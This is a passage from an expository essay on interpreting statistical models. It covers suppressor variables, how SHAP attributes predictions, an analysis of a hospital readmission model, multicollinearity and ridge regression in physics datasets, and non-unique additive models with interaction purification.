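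A much simpler measure, the covariance between each channel and the outcome, did the same without requiring a model. For least-squares regression, this covariance is exactly proportional to the corrected pattern, so the correction discards what was specific to the regression. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) raises the related objection that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions. Two models that use different parts of a brain image but make identical predictions would get identical patterns. A pattern could even highlight an area that the model ignores. The pattern therefore describes the data and cannot replace the weights as a description of the model.

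Brain researchers still use the correction. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it before interpreting classifier weights physiologically, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea beyond linear models.

Others think the danger of reading weights directly has been exaggerated. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) added artificial signals to chosen channels in electrode recordings from one epilepsy patient's brain. Channels without a signal ranked too high only when the signal was weak, and in most cases they were unlikely to reach the top ten. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights are sometimes a fair guide to the signal, but that it is hard to tell when. They did not vary how the noise was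 correlated across channels, which matters most in Wilming and colleagues' formula. Signal strength does not appear in that formula, so the better results with strong signals may be partly due to the fitting methods, which penalise large weights and gain little from cancelling noise once the signal is clear.

### Statements that the formula can and cannot settle

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a medical example of a suppressor in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would compare each patient's blood pressure with what is normal at that age, and so would give age a negative coefficient. A doctor might conclude that getting older protects against the disease, or that the model is faulty.

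Ustun and Rudin observe that the signs of coefficients often conflict with experts' views because inputs are correlated, and that some researchers respond by ruling out unexpected signs. This makes a model easier to accept but can also make it worse. In the heartbeat example, a rule against negative weights would set the weight of x₂ to zero, and the model would no longer be perfect.

The formula alone cannot show whether an input is a suppressor. A lender might also use x₁ − x₂, with income as x₁ and rent as x₂. If income and rent vary independently, each is informative about the borrower, and neither cancels noise in the other. In the 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues conclude that even simple models, including additive ones, "cannot be univocally interpreted without knowledge of the causal structure" of their training data. They and Chang and colleagues are mostly talking about different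 statements. Chang and colleagues are right about what the formula computes, but it does not reveal an input's role in the data, as Haufe and colleagues correctly point out.

The model multiplies the first-week hazard by about 2.6 for a stay of less than a day, compared with the next band of stays and with all other inputs equal. This is exact as a statement about the model, but only an estimate of how much real patients who match on those other inputs differ. The narrow interval from 0.96 to 0.98 assumes that the model has the right form, and Chang and colleagues computed it with a fast approximation (mean-field variational inference) that tends to understate uncertainty when inputs are correlated. The coefficient cannot show whether short-stay patients as a whole return more often, though a simple count of the hospital records could. It also cannot show, on its own, whether keeping those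 patients in hospital longer would have helped them.

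## Reading coefficients compared with explaining a model afterwards

Because anyone can read the readmission model's coefficients, Chang and colleagues used the model to test a post hoc method. They ran SHAP on it as if it were a black box, then compared the inputs SHAP ranked highest with those that had the largest coefficients. The two lists differed, and the team concluded that SHAP is misleading. That conclusion is only partly justified, because SHAP values and coefficients measure different things.

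### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP explains one prediction at a time by dividing the gap between that prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing this gap from game theory, where it is used to share a team's winnings among the players.

SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the average prediction. Suppose a model gives a risk score of 10 to patients who have both diabetes and kidney disease, and 0 to everyone else. If half of all patients have each disease, independently, a quarter have both and the average score is 2.5. A patient with both diseases scores 10, which is 7.5 points above the average, and SHAP divides those points between the two diseases. If we reveal the diabetes first, the average score rises to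 5, because half of diabetic patients also have kidney disease. Diabetes gets 2.5 points and kidney disease gets 5. If we reveal the kidney disease first, the credits swap. SHAP averages over all orders, so each disease gets 3.75.

Lundberg and Lee show that only this rule divides a prediction into a sum of contributions while meeting three conditions. The contributions and the starting average must add up to the prediction. An absent input must have a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution must not fall.

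The rule still needs a definition of the average prediction when only some inputs are known. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by averaging over cases that share the known values. They also offer a simplification that keeps the known values and fills in the rest from randomly chosen cases. The two methods give the same answer if the inputs are independent.

For a linear model, the second option leads to a short formula:

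SHAP value = coefficient × (input − average of that input)

In the test-score model, suppose that 80% of mothers finished high school and that their average IQ is 100. The average prediction is then 86.9. For a child whose mother finished high school and has an IQ of 110, the prediction is 93.7. Schooling contributes 5.95 × (1 − 0.8), or 1.2 points, to the difference from the average, and IQ contributes 0.564 × 10, or 5.6 points. The schooling contribution is much smaller than its coefficient because most mothers finished high school. For a child whose mother did not finish, the schooling contribution would be −4.8 points.

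With many inputs, there are too many orders to work through. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, study a common shortcut that is itself a regression. KernelSHAP picks random subsets of the inputs, computes the average prediction with each subset revealed, and finds the contributions that best reproduce those averages. To rank inputs across a whole dataset, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values over many cases.

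### The test on the readmission model

Chang and colleagues applied KernelSHAP to the predicted risk of return or death within 30 days. The four highest-ranked inputs were categories of diagnoses and treatments from the patient's recent quarterly history. This ranking did not match the coefficients for the first week or for later weeks. Length of stay ranked first among the first-week coefficients, and an acute main diagnosis, a hospital stay in the previous quarter and leaving hospital against medical advice were also strong predictors.

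The team wrote that SHAP "failed in coming close to the ground-truth" and that it fails to identify the inputs a model uses "whenever features are correlated". They considered this typical of post hoc methods, which they called inherently untrustworthy. But in their comparison they assumed that the input with the largest coefficient must also be the most important by SHAP's measure, and this is not true even in a simple linear model.

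### Two correct rankings of the same inputs

Take a yes-or-no input with coefficient β, and let p be the share of patients with a "yes". Its average value is p, so by Lundberg and Lee's formula its SHAP value is β(1 − p) for a patient with a "yes" and −βp for a patient with a "no". The average absolute value is therefore

p × |β|(1 − p) + (1 − p) × |β|p = 2p(1 − p)|β|

An input can thus have a large coefficient but a low SHAP rank simply because it is rare. The last column below shows Shapley Effects, another measure Covert and Lee discuss, which divides the variance of the predictions among the inputs. For independent yes-or-no inputs in a linear model, each input's share equals β²p(1 − p).

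| Share of patients with "yes" | Coefficient | Average absolute SHAP | Shapley Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |

The rare input has five times the coefficient of the common one but a fifth of its average SHAP value, and the two are almost tied on Shapley Effects. These figures are all correct. A doctor treating a patient with the rare condition needs the coefficient, which shows how much the condition changes that patient's prediction. Someone who wants to know which inputs account for most of the variation in predicted risk across a hospital would do better with one of the other two measures. Recoding the readmission inputs as yes-or-no did not remove the disagreement between the measures, because recoding does not adjust for how common each "yes" is.

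The formula applies only approximately to the readmission test, because the model is linear in the log hazard and SHAP was applied to the 30-day risk. That choice of outcome also gives the rankings another reason to differ. The main comparison used first-week coefficients, and the effect of a very short stay disappears after the first week. In the earlier example of a patient with a 20% risk, the first week contributes 0.07 of a total hazard of 0.227, or less than a third. Coefficients also tended to grow in later periods, according to the supplement to the preprint by Chang and colleagues. Comparing SHAP with those later coefficients solves part of the timing problem, but it still ranks inputs by coefficient size, regardless of how common they are.

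The four inputs at the top of the SHAP ranking may also affect predictions in a way their coefficients do not show. A history code can change a prediction both through its own coefficient and by moving the patient into a history group with a different baseline risk. If the SHAP calculation reassigned patients to groups as it changed their codes, it would have counted both effects, whereas the coefficient ranking counts only the first.

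Finally, the SHAP estimates were probably unreliable. The team ran KernelSHAP with 2,400 samples, but the published model has 3,143 inputs. With fewer samples than inputs, many different sets of SHAP values fit the samples equally well, and the matrix KernelSHAP has to invert has no inverse. The team ran into this error and added a tiny constant (10⁻⁸) to the matrix's diagonal, which lets the computer produce an answer but doesn't supply the missing information. Covert and Lee recommend sampling until the uncertainty in every estimate is small, for instance 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest SHAP values. Chang and colleagues describe no such check.

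They defend their calculation as a reasonable picture of how SHAP performs on a real problem with many inputs. It took about five hours on a supercomputer, and memory limits restricted it to 5,000 training examples. This is fair evidence that SHAP can be impractical at this scale, but not that accurate SHAP values would have misled anyone. A better test would use SHAP to explain the log hazard within one period, with each patient's group held fixed. The correct SHAP values would then follow directly from the coefficients, so any difference in KernelSHAP's output would be an error.

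### Correlated inputs and interactions

In a linear model, the version of SHAP that fills in unrevealed inputs from random cases gives the coefficient formula whether or not the inputs are correlated, so the claim that SHAP fails whenever inputs are correlated is too broad. The criticism is stronger for the version that averages over cases that share the revealed values. Suppose a model uses only x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. Revealing x₂ first also reveals x₁, so x₂ gets all the credit in that order and none in the other. On average x₂ gets half the credit, although the model doesn't use it. This might suit someone who wants to know which inputs carry information, but it is a poor guide to what the model computes.

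Filling in values at random avoids this problem by running the model on cases that could never occur, such as a stay of more than 30 days that did not last one day. This is harmless in a linear formula, but a black box's output on impossible cases may be almost arbitrary, because no training data constrained it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to such cases among the established criticisms of SHAP, along with research showing that an adversary can manipulate SHAP's output.

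Günther and colleagues also show how interactions between inputs can mislead a reader. They imagine a doctor using a model to predict heart disease in a 43-year-old patient. The patient's SHAP value for age is −0.22, and in a plot of other patients, the SHAP values for age are near zero at 53. The doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. In one of their examples, the SHAP values appear to rise with age, yet the predicted risk falls when they increase only the patient's age. The SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, may also depend on age, which can cause this mismatch. It cannot occur in an additive model, because there SHAP recovers each input's own curve exactly.

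SHAP is therefore easiest to interpret for simple models, which people can most easily understand without it. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Anyone with a linear model's coefficients and the frequency of each input can calculate its SHAP ranking, but the ranking alone is not enough to recover the coefficients or predict a new patient's risk. Chang and colleagues are right that the ranking lacks useful units in this sense. Individual SHAP values are in the units of the prediction, but averaging their absolute values discards the direction of each effect and the size of the input change that produced it.

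Even so, coefficient size is an imperfect standard for testing SHAP. The Alan Turing Institute's *Coefficient Magnitudes (in Linear Models)* warns that correlated inputs may split importance between them. A group of related diagnoses could strongly affect the predictions even if each diagnosis has a small coefficient.

### How much of a black box an explanation recovers

If a black box predicts better than any readable model, the choice is between a complete explanation of a weaker model and a partial explanation of a stronger one. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how much is lost with a partial explanation. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

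For SHAP, they plotted each input's SHAP values against the input, averaged them within up to 20 bins to get a curve, and added the curves together to make a predictor. They did not fit the curves to the outcome, so refitting could not make up for a poor explanation. They repeated this for three other explanation methods and four kinds of black box on 13 real datasets. On held-out data, the SHAP predictor reproduced about 80% of the variance in the black boxes' predictions. When they shuffled the values within each curve, the predictor did worse than always guessing the average, so the score depended on the content of the explanation.

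They also tested how well each predictor matched the real outcomes:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model, because an organisation could keep the black box's extra accuracy and explanations of the black box would still convey nearly as much about the task as an additive model would. They accept that this kind of measure cannot settle the debate, which is also about whether people can audit and contest decisions.

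The evidence weakens the claim that post hoc explanations are generally worthless, but these explanations leave out the part of the black box that makes it more accurate. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, which a sum of separate curves cannot represent. SHAP divides an interaction's effect among the inputs, as in the diabetes example, without showing that the inputs interacted. The curves are therefore least helpful in explaining why the black box and an additive model disagree about a patient. The study's additive model had no joint terms for pairs of inputs, which some readable models include, so the gap of 0.017 may overstate the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model.

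A predictor can also match the outcomes well without using the inputs as the black box does. Selbæk and Hammer reply with a theorem about a different kind of explanation, partial dependence curves, which show how the average prediction changes with one input. If the inputs are independent, the sum of these curves is the best possible additive summary of the model. In simulations with correlated inputs, they measured how much the match improved when a regression could rescale each curve. The improvement was about 1% to 2% at a correlation of 0.3, which they regard as the loss from dependence in typical data. At a correlation of 0.85, it was 59% for a neural network and 4% for a random forest. Rescaling can correct a curve's height but not its shape, so these figures could understate the loss. They also excluded one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly for one model that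 the result dominated the averages.

The results may not apply to hospital claims data, because every input in the readmission model is yes-or-no. Selbæk and Hammer excluded datasets in which more than 60% of the inputs were yes-or-no, since such inputs cannot distinguish between methods that fit curves. The black boxes in the readmission study were also not clearly more accurate, so there was little to gain by accepting a partial explanation.

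### Approximate explanations as hypotheses

*Position*, a 2024 workshop paper by Oh, defends the use of post hoc explanation in scientific research. Oh starts from studies which found that what human experts pay attention to often differs from the reasons they give afterwards. People still rely on experts whose judgements have proved sound, and Oh argues that we could accept post hoc explanations of a model on similar grounds, if they reliably lead to knowledge.

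Rudin objects that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Oh accepts this but points out that scientists often learn from simplified models, as long as they state the limits of the simplification and test its predictions. An explanation of a medical model, for example, might suggest a biological mechanism that researchers could check against other evidence. An explanation that exposes bad reasoning in the model would also be useful. Oh adds that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so it would be inconsistent to accept such a model but reject a simplified account of a black box.

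The last comparison leaves out a difference that matters to Rudin's argument. An interpretable model approximates the world, and a post hoc explanation adds a second approximation, of the model itself. The second may be worth accepting if the black box approximates the world much better, but it is an avoidable loss if a readable model predicts equally well. The comparison with experts has a similar weakness, because a chess master's wins are evidence of good moves, not of accurate explanations. Likewise, a model's accuracy does not show that its SHAP values explain it accurately.

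Oh's case is strongest where an explanation serves as a hypothesis that researchers can test independently. Oh excludes methods that do no better than assigning importance at random, and cites research that found many popular methods to be no better than that. The defence therefore applies to a method only once someone has shown that the method works for the task. It gives less support to using explanations for individual decisions, since a doctor who has to discharge a patient today cannot wait for a study to check the explanation.

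## Unstable coefficients when inputs are correlated

Correlated inputs can make coefficients unstable, in addition to splitting importance between the inputs, as the Turing Institute warns. When inputs closely track one another (multicollinearity), a regression can give one a large positive coefficient and another a large negative one, and a second sample from the same population may reverse the signs. Someone reading the coefficients to learn about patients or materials would then draw different conclusions from each sample.

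### Solving for the weights

Suppose researchers predict a measure of heart damage from a patient's blood pressure in the left arm and in the right arm. They first standardise all three quantities, rescaling each to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The two pressures have a correlation of r with each other, and correlations of R₁ (left) and R₂ (right) with the outcome. Least squares chooses weights that leave the prediction errors uncorrelated with both inputs, because any remaining correlation could be used to improve the predictions. This gives two equations:

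w₁ + r × w₂ = R₁

r × w₁ + w₂ = R₂

For any number of inputs, the same reasoning gives Cw = R, where C is the table of correlations among the inputs and R lists their correlations with the outcome. The solution is

w = C⁻¹R

where C⁻¹ is the matrix inverse of C. If the inputs are uncorrelated, each weight equals that input's correlation with the outcome. If one input is an exact combination of the others, C has no inverse and infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well.

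Strongly correlated inputs come close to that second case. For two inputs, the left arm's weight is

w₁ = (R₁ − r × R₂) / (1 − r²)

and swapping R₁ and R₂ gives the right arm's weight. If the pressures have a correlation of 0.99, the denominator is only 0.0199, so a tiny change in the numerator has a large effect:

| Correlations with outcome (left, right) | Left weight | Right weight | Share of variance explained |
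|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.52 | −0.74 | 1.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.51, 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.52, 0.50 | 1.26 | −0.74 | 0.28 |

In the first row, left-arm pressure has a negative weight, even though higher pressure in that arm goes with more heart damage. A reader might conclude that raising the pressure in that arm protects the heart. From the third row, the same reader would conclude this about the right arm.

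### The variance inflation factor

A coefficient in a least-squares model depends only on the part of its input that the other inputs cannot predict. To measure that part, we can regress the input on all the others. If they explain a share R² of its variance, a share of 1 − R² is left over. (This R² describes how well the inputs predict each other and has nothing to do with the outcome.) The variance of the coefficient from sample to sample is then

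(unexplained variance of the outcome / number of cases) × 1 / (1 − R²)

The last term is the variance inflation factor. For the two arms, R² is 0.99², or 0.98, and the factor is about 50. With 100 patients, each weight has a standard error of 0.60, compared with 0.085 if the pressures were uncorrelated. Researchers would need about 50 times as many patients to reduce the standard error to 0.085.

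A common rule of thumb treats a variance inflation factor above 10 as a problem, which corresponds to the other inputs explaining more than 90% of that input's variance. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* cites a suggestion that even a factor of 3 can be too high. The formula may also understate the instability, because textbooks usually derive it by assuming that the linear model is true. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* and show that the formula then gives only a lower bound, because the weights can also vary with the particular input values in the sample.

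### Why similar inputs get opposite signs

The weights in the first row of the table are easier to understand if we split them into a part that the arms share and a part that has opposite signs for the two arms:

shared part = ½(R₁ + R₂) / (1 + r) = 0.51 / 1.99 = 0.26

opposing part = ½(R₂ − R₁) / (1 − r) = 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.00

The left weight is 0.26 − 1.00 and the right weight is 0.26 + 1.00. The divisors are the eigenvalues of C. The first, 1.99, measures how much the two pressures vary together, and the second, 0.01, measures how much they vary in opposite directions. Few patients have very different pressures in their two arms, so the data contain little information about the effect of a gap between them. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies any correlation between that gap and the outcome by a hundred, whether the correlation is real or due to chance.

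An error in the opposing part also barely worsens the predictions. Removing that part leaves both weights at 0.26 and reduces the explained variance only from 0.28 to 0.26, whereas adding 1.00 to the shared part would make the predictions far worse than always guessing the average. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the weights are right. Sharma and colleagues call directions with small eigenvalues "soft modes", by analogy with physical systems that can move a long way in some directions using little energy.

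The same thing happens with longer lists of inputs. If neighbouring inputs are similar, alternately adding and subtracting them gives a combination that barely varies across the data, so it has a small eigenvalue. Least squares magnifies such combinations, so the weights zigzag along the list.

### Superconductors and glass

Sharma and colleagues, who are physicists, set two requirements for giving weights a physical meaning. The weights should be *statistically robust*, meaning that another sample from the same conditions would give similar values. They should also be *physically consistent*, meaning that similar inputs have weights of the same sign and comparable size, and no weight is enormous.

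They tested both conditions on two datasets. One covers 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The model predicts that temperature from 81 inputs: the number of elements in the material, plus ten statistical summaries (such as the mean, geometric mean and range) of eight properties of those elements, such as atomic mass and radius. The other dataset covers 40,000 particles in computer simulations of a liquid close to becoming a glass. The model predicts how far each particle will move, and its 60 inputs are six properties of the particle's surroundings, such as density and energy, each averaged over ten distances.

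For each dataset, the team fitted least squares to 500 random resamples with ten cases per input, which they consider a realistic size for many applications. The models predicted well, but their weights were not robust, with standard deviations across the resamples that were often as large as their averages, or larger. A researcher with only one such sample could easily have got the wrong sign for a weight.

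The team then repeated the analysis with 200 cases per input, or 16,200 superconductors and 12,000 particles. The weights varied much less, and the models explained about 74% of the variance in both training and test data, so overfitting was not the problem. Yet the average weights hardly changed, and similar inputs still had weights with opposite signs. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses had weights with opposite signs, even though they are strongly correlated with each other and correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction. In the glass data, the weights zigzagged from one averaging distance to the next.

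The weighted mean of the atomic radius has one of the largest weights in the superconductor model, and its variance inflation factor is around 10,000. The other 80 inputs therefore predict about 99.99% of its variance, and the standard error of its weight is about 100 times what it would be without the correlations. Even with 16,200 materials, that standard error is about 0.4 by the formula above. The variance inflation factors for the glass data are even higher.

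These results are strong evidence that a regression can predict well and still have unreliable weights. The failure of physical consistency is harder to judge. Once a larger sample has steadied the weights, their opposite signs reflect a real pattern in the data. The gap between the mean and the geometric mean of a set of masses is zero if the masses are equal and tends to grow as they become more unequal, so opposite weights on the two might mean that the critical temperature is related to how unequal the masses are. But the model also includes the standard deviation and the range of the masses, so the weight for the mean describes a change in the masses with those held fixed too. Physicists have no name for such a change and might never observe it by itself. As with suppressor variables, a surprising sign can be correct, so physical consistency tests whether people can make sense of a weight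 more than whether the weight is accurate.

### What a ridge penalty changes

Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, is a common remedy. It chooses the weights that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty, α, multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. The solution becomes

w = (C + αI)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix, so that α is added to each diagonal entry of C. This raises every eigenvalue by α. In the blood pressure example, a penalty of 0.1 changes the divisors from 1.99 and 0.01 to 2.09 and 0.11. The shared part of the weights barely changes, from 0.26 to 0.24, but the opposing part falls from 1.00 to 0.09. The weights are now 0.15 for the left arm and 0.33 for the right, and the explained variance has fallen only from 0.28 to 0.26.

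Two positive weights may be wrong, even though they look more sensible. Suppose that a gap between the arms is a sign of a narrowed artery, and that the true weights are −0.74 and 1.26. Ridge regression with this penalty would still give about 0.15 and 0.33, and data from a million patients would make these estimates more precise without correcting them. If the true weights were both 0.26, ridge would get them almost exactly right. With 100 patients, the ridge weights would have a standard error of about 0.07 in either case, so their stability does not show which case is real.

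*Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) describes the penalty as a prior belief that the weights are scattered around zero, and shows that ridge always gives identical inputs identical weights. The method itself therefore produces an even split between two near-copies, so the split is not a discovery about them. *Elliptical Insights* (2013), which calls ridge popular "if questionable", explains an older interpretation of the penalty as adding fictitious cases. A penalty of 0.1 is like adding one invented patient for every ten real ones. Among the invented patients, the pressures in the two arms are unrelated and heart damage is always average.

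The assumption is often worth making. Hastie simulated data with 54 inputs, 100 cases and known true weights. The least-squares weights were "wild but unbiased", while ridge weights with a well-chosen penalty were much closer to the truth. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the general formula. The expected squared error of the ridge weights is the sum of their squared bias, which grows with the penalty, and their variance, which shrinks as the penalty grows. When data are scarce, the fall in variance can easily be larger than the rise in squared bias. The ridge weights are then better estimates on the whole, but any one of them may still have the wrong sign.

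In the superconductor and glass data, a penalty of 0.1 made the weights much steadier and removed most of the zigzag. The weights also tended to have the same signs as the inputs' simple correlations with the outcome. But a large enough penalty makes the weights proportional to those correlations in any dataset, so the agreement is not independent support for the weights. With such a penalty, a reader could get the same ranking of inputs from a table of correlations, without fitting a regression.

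Sharma and colleagues also found a limit on how unstable ridge weights can be. With a penalty of α, no input's variance inflation factor can exceed 1/(4α), so a penalty of 0.025 keeps every factor at or below 10. In the middle range of penalties, the largest factor came close to 1/(4α) in both physics datasets and in five others, on subjects such as wine quality and online news. The team could include one of the five, on El Niño, even though it has no outcome variable, because the factor depends only on the inputs and the penalty. For the same reason, a low factor cannot show that the weights correctly describe how the inputs relate to an outcome.

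Analysts also have to choose the size of the penalty. They usually pick the value that predicts best on held-out data, but many values may predict almost equally well. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, using 276 inputs that describe the positions of particles in a simulated glass. As they varied the penalty over several orders of magnitude, the weights changed chaotically while accuracy stayed nearly constant. The weights stabilized only at penalties of about 0.1 and above, where accuracy was starting to fall. The team tentatively chose 0.1 because it made the calculation numerically stable. At that value, the correlation between predicted and actual movement was 0.85, compared with 0.87 without a penalty. Choosing the penalty for accuracy alone could have produced very different weights.

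### Grouping inputs and reporting uncertainty

Some statisticians think the problem is less that inputs are correlated than how people interpret the coefficients. *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) argues that the usual interpretation of a coefficient, which holds the other inputs constant, is unrealistic when inputs are correlated. Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, blames mental shortcuts researchers take when interpreting models, which can mislead them even when inputs are uncorrelated.

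One response is to consider the correlated inputs together. In the blood pressure example, the two weights add up to 0.51 in every row of the table. With 100 patients, this sum has a standard error of 0.085, while each weight has a standard error of 0.60. The data therefore provide a fairly precise estimate of the expected difference in the outcome when both pressures are one standard deviation higher, but almost no information about either arm alone.

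*A group-based approach to the least squares regression for handling multicollinearity* (Tsao, 2018) builds a method on this fact. Tsao simulated 1,000 sets of outcomes for 12 cases with six inputs, including two strongly correlated pairs. The variance of the estimated weighted average effect was about 0.03 for each pair, while the variances of the individual coefficient estimates ranged from 0.8 to 2.2. Tsao argues that the average effect is also more useful in practice, because strongly correlated inputs tend to change together.

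Tsao also keeps or drops each group as a whole when choosing which inputs to include. In 100 simulated runs, this method found the correct model 45 times, compared with 14 for a standard method that considers inputs individually. But in that simulation, the two inputs in each pair either both mattered or both did not. When Tsao made only one input in a pair matter, the grouped method could no longer find the correct model, because it could not drop the other input on its own. Grouping can therefore help establish whether blood pressure matters, but not which arm to measure.

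Another response is to keep the individual coefficients and report how uncertain they are. *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* (Gregorich, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers sometimes have to accept large standard errors to answer their original question, and should then report how the inputs are correlated and how this affects the results. A reader who sees that the left arm's weight is −0.74 with a standard error of 0.60 is unlikely to conclude that high pressure in that arm protects the heart.

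This works only if the method measures the uncertainty properly. The readmission model's intervals come from an approximation that treats the uncertainty in each coefficient as independent of the others. In a simple linear model without a penalty, this approximation removes the variance inflation factor. In the blood pressure example, it would reduce each weight's standard error from 0.60 to 0.085. The readmission model is more complicated, so the size of the error there is unknown, but its narrow intervals are poor evidence that the data can separate the effects of overlapping diagnoses. Even correct intervals address only statistical robustness, and the zigzagging weights would also have narrow intervals in a large enough sample.

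### Choosing inputs by theory

Many researchers deal with correlated inputs by dropping one of them. If we drop the left arm, the right arm's weight becomes 0.52 and the model explains 27% of the variance, almost as much as before. The new weight is steady, but it also reflects whatever the left arm would have contributed. A reader who sees only the final model might conclude that pressure in the left arm is irrelevant. *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection With an Iterative Approach* warns that excluding inputs because their correlation exceeds some threshold means deciding too early which ones are relevant, and can hide a biological pathway that the study was meant to examine.

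Gregorich and colleagues show how such rules can go wrong, using a model of yearly global temperatures from 1880 to 2014. Its inputs are carbon dioxide emissions and the calendar year, which stands in for slow natural changes, and their correlation is 0.93. Following one standard diagnostic would mean removing emissions, the input whose effect the analysis is meant to estimate. Removing the year instead would mix the effect of emissions with that of other changes over time. Although they stress that the example is an illustration and not serious climate research, the problem is general. When the aim is to separate two influences, a high correlation makes this harder, but both inputs are still needed.

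The diagnostics can also fail to detect a redundant input. In scans of 176 COVID-19 patients, two measures of lung damage each predicted severe disease when used alone. When Gregorich and colleagues put both in one model, the odds ratio for one of them fell from 1.94 to 0.99, so it no longer had a clear association with severity. None of the three diagnostics they tried had indicated that either measure should be dropped.

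Knowledge of the subject can sometimes lead to better inputs. In blood tests, the total white cell count includes neutrophils, the most common type in the patients Gregorich and colleagues studied. The neutrophil count and the total have a correlation of 0.982 and a variance inflation factor of 28. Replacing the total with the count of all other white cells reduces the factor to 1.8. The predictions stay exactly the same because the new inputs contain the same information, but the meaning of the neutrophil coefficient changes. It originally compared patients with equal totals, so a patient with more neutrophils had to have fewer cells of other types. Now it compares patients with the same number of other cells. This new comparison is easier to understand and can be estimated more precisely, but a researcher who needs the original one would face the same uncertainty as before.

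The glass research is the clearest evidence that the choice of inputs matters. Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried lasso regression, which uses a different penalty that sets some weights to exactly zero. It reduced the 276 general-purpose inputs to a short list, but several of the shortest models kept two inputs with a correlation of 0.99. Combining correlated inputs into principal components and keeping the two that best predicted movement worked better. With the general-purpose inputs, these two components reached a correlation of only 0.55 with actual movement. With 60 inputs physicists had chosen for their physical meaning, two components reached 0.81, compared with 0.86 for a regression on all 60.

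The stronger of these two components mostly reflects how tightly particles are packed at intermediate distances, which makes physical sense. The largest contribution to the other comes from a measure of sixfold symmetry, but that measure correlates poorly with movement, and the simulated glass has no strong sixfold order. The 2026 study likewise recommends selecting inputs, but it does not test which selection method works best. Sharma and colleagues suggest using no more than a handful of inputs, in keeping with how physicists build theories, and acknowledge that they know of no robust numerical criterion for how much accuracy to give up for fewer inputs.

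## Different readable models with the same accuracy

Even with a few well-chosen inputs, there is rarely only one readable model. Sometimes several formulas for the same model give every patient the same prediction but seem to mean different things. In other cases, different models are about equally accurate overall but give individual patients different predictions.

### One model written in several ways

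Many additive models include interactions, which are extra terms for pairs of inputs. The risk score used earlier to explain SHAP has one:

| | No kidney disease | Kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 10 |

An additive model can produce these four scores in several ways, including these three:

| Version | Starting value | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Interaction |
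|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 with both diseases |
| B | 0 | +10 | +10 | −10 with at least one disease |
| C | 2.5 | +2.5 with, −2.5 without | +2.5 with, −2.5 without | +2.5 with both or neither, −2.5 with exactly one |

For a patient with both diseases, version B gives 10 + 10 − 10 = 10, and for a patient with only diabetes it gives 10 − 10 = 0. The other versions give the same scores. But a reader of version A would conclude that neither disease matters by itself, while a reader of version B would conclude that each is dangerous and that the interaction is protective. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example to show that identical models can lead to contradictory interpretations.

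Ordinary regressions have this problem too. In Gelman and Hill's second test-score model, the slope for maternal IQ is 1.1 if the mother did not finish high school and 0.6 if she did, so the product of schooling and IQ has a coefficient of about −0.5. The schooling coefficient compares children whose mothers finished high school with those whose mothers did not, when the mothers' IQ is zero. If we subtract 100 from each mother's IQ before fitting the model, that coefficient falls by 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, but the predictions stay the same.

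### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction as variation in the outcome that no smaller set of inputs can account for. Their method, purification, moves everything else into the single-input effects.

In version A, the interaction table is the same as the table of scores. Suppose each of its four cells contains the same number of patients. The diabetes row averages 5, so we subtract 5 from both of its cells and add 5 to the effect of having diabetes. The columns now average −2.5 and 2.5. We then move those averages into the effect of kidney disease, which leaves 2.5 or −2.5 in every cell. The diabetes effect is now 0 for patients without diabetes and 5 for those with it, and moving its average of 2.5 into the starting value gives version C. Starting from version B gives the same result. If the groups differ in size, the method uses weighted averages and repeats these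 steps until every row and column averages zero, which usually takes only a few passes.

Purification gives a unique reading only after someone has chosen the population it should describe. If only one patient in ten has kidney disease, regardless of diabetes, the diabetes row averages 1 instead of 5. The purified gap between patients with and without diabetes then falls from 5 to 1, although the model has not changed. Lengerich and colleagues tried weighting every cell equally, by the training data, and by a blend of the two, and found that the choice could change the effects greatly.

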